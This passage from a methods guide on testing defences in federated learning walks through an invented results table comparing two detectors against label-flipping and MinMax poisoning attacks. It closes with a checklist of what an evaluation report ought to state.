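4. Reduce the seeds from ten to no fewer than six.

The clean runs should stay, because the threshold, the FPR and the measurement of harm all depend on them.

### Reading a results table

These invented results are for one setting of the plan, with $\alpha = 0.5$, 20 attackers and ten seeds. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals, calculated by resampling the runs.

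| | No defence | Length limit | Detector X | Detector Y | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, clean runs | – | – | 1.2% (0.6–1.9) | 0.9% (0–2.7) | – |
| TPR, label flipping | – | – | 96% (92–99) | 81% (74–88) | 100% |
| TPR, MinMax | – | – | 22% (12–33) | 48% (35–60) | 100% |
| Accuracy, clean runs | 80% | 80% | 80% | 79% | – |
| Accuracy, label flipping | 72% | 74% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
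| Accuracy, MinMax | 61% | 70% | 64% | 71% | 79% |

A reader should start with the FPR, because the TPRs are comparable only if the detectors raise false alarms at similar rates. The rates are similar here, but Y's interval is wider. All nine of Y's false flags came from one run, so Y may raise more false alarms on a particular kind of partition, and the tester should look at that run's data.

X is better against label flipping and Y is better against MinMax. Averaged over the two attacks, X catches 59 per cent of attackers and Y 65 per cent, but these averages don't show the more important result, that X misses nearly four in five attackers under MinMax. MinMax is also the more damaging attack, as it lowers accuracy by 19 points without a defence, compared with 8 for label flipping.

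Under MinMax, Y prevents 56 per cent of the avoidable harm and X prevents 17 per cent. The length limit, a baseline that doesn't detect anyone, prevents 50 per cent. Suppose the paired difference in accuracy between Y and the length limit is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4. The test then gives no good reason to prefer Y for protecting the model. An operator who wants to expel attackers might still choose Y, because the length limit can't identify them, but about half the attackers would remain.

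### Reporting checklist

The six pitfalls Khan and colleagues identified concern data, training, federations, attacks and metrics. A report also has to cover thresholds, repeated runs and tuning, which are not among them.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the detector judges updates, clients or runs; the rule for removing clients; which cases count as malicious |
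| Server | Which updates, past records and reference data it receives; any secure aggregation or privacy noise |
| Federation | Number of clients, number drawn per round, rounds and local steps |
| Attackers | Their share, how the tester chose them, when they took part, and how many malicious updates arrived |
| Data | Dataset, partition method, a measure of unevenness, amounts per client, and clients with rare data |
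| Fixed attacks | Settings, start round, and the harm each does with the detector off |
| Adaptive attack | What the attacker knows, how many configurations the tester tried, and the most harm at each detection rate |
| Threshold | The calibration runs, the target FPR, and the FPR on clean runs that didn't set the threshold |
| Leaks | Anything the detector received that a real server would lack, and the results without it |
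| Tuning | Configurations tried for each method, and the seeds and attacks used |
| Detection | Counts, TPR, FPR and precision for every attack; the worst attack; early, middle and late training |
| Effect on the model | Accuracy overall, for the worst class and for the worst-served clients; attack success rate for backdoors |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, intervals from resampling whole runs, and any runs that failed or that the tester left out |
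| Comparisons | The main comparison, named in advance; paired differences; the number of other comparisons |
| Baselines | No defence, length limit, random flagging and perfect removal |
| Cost | Computing time per round and storage |
| Materials | Code, seeds, partitions and every client's suspicion scores |
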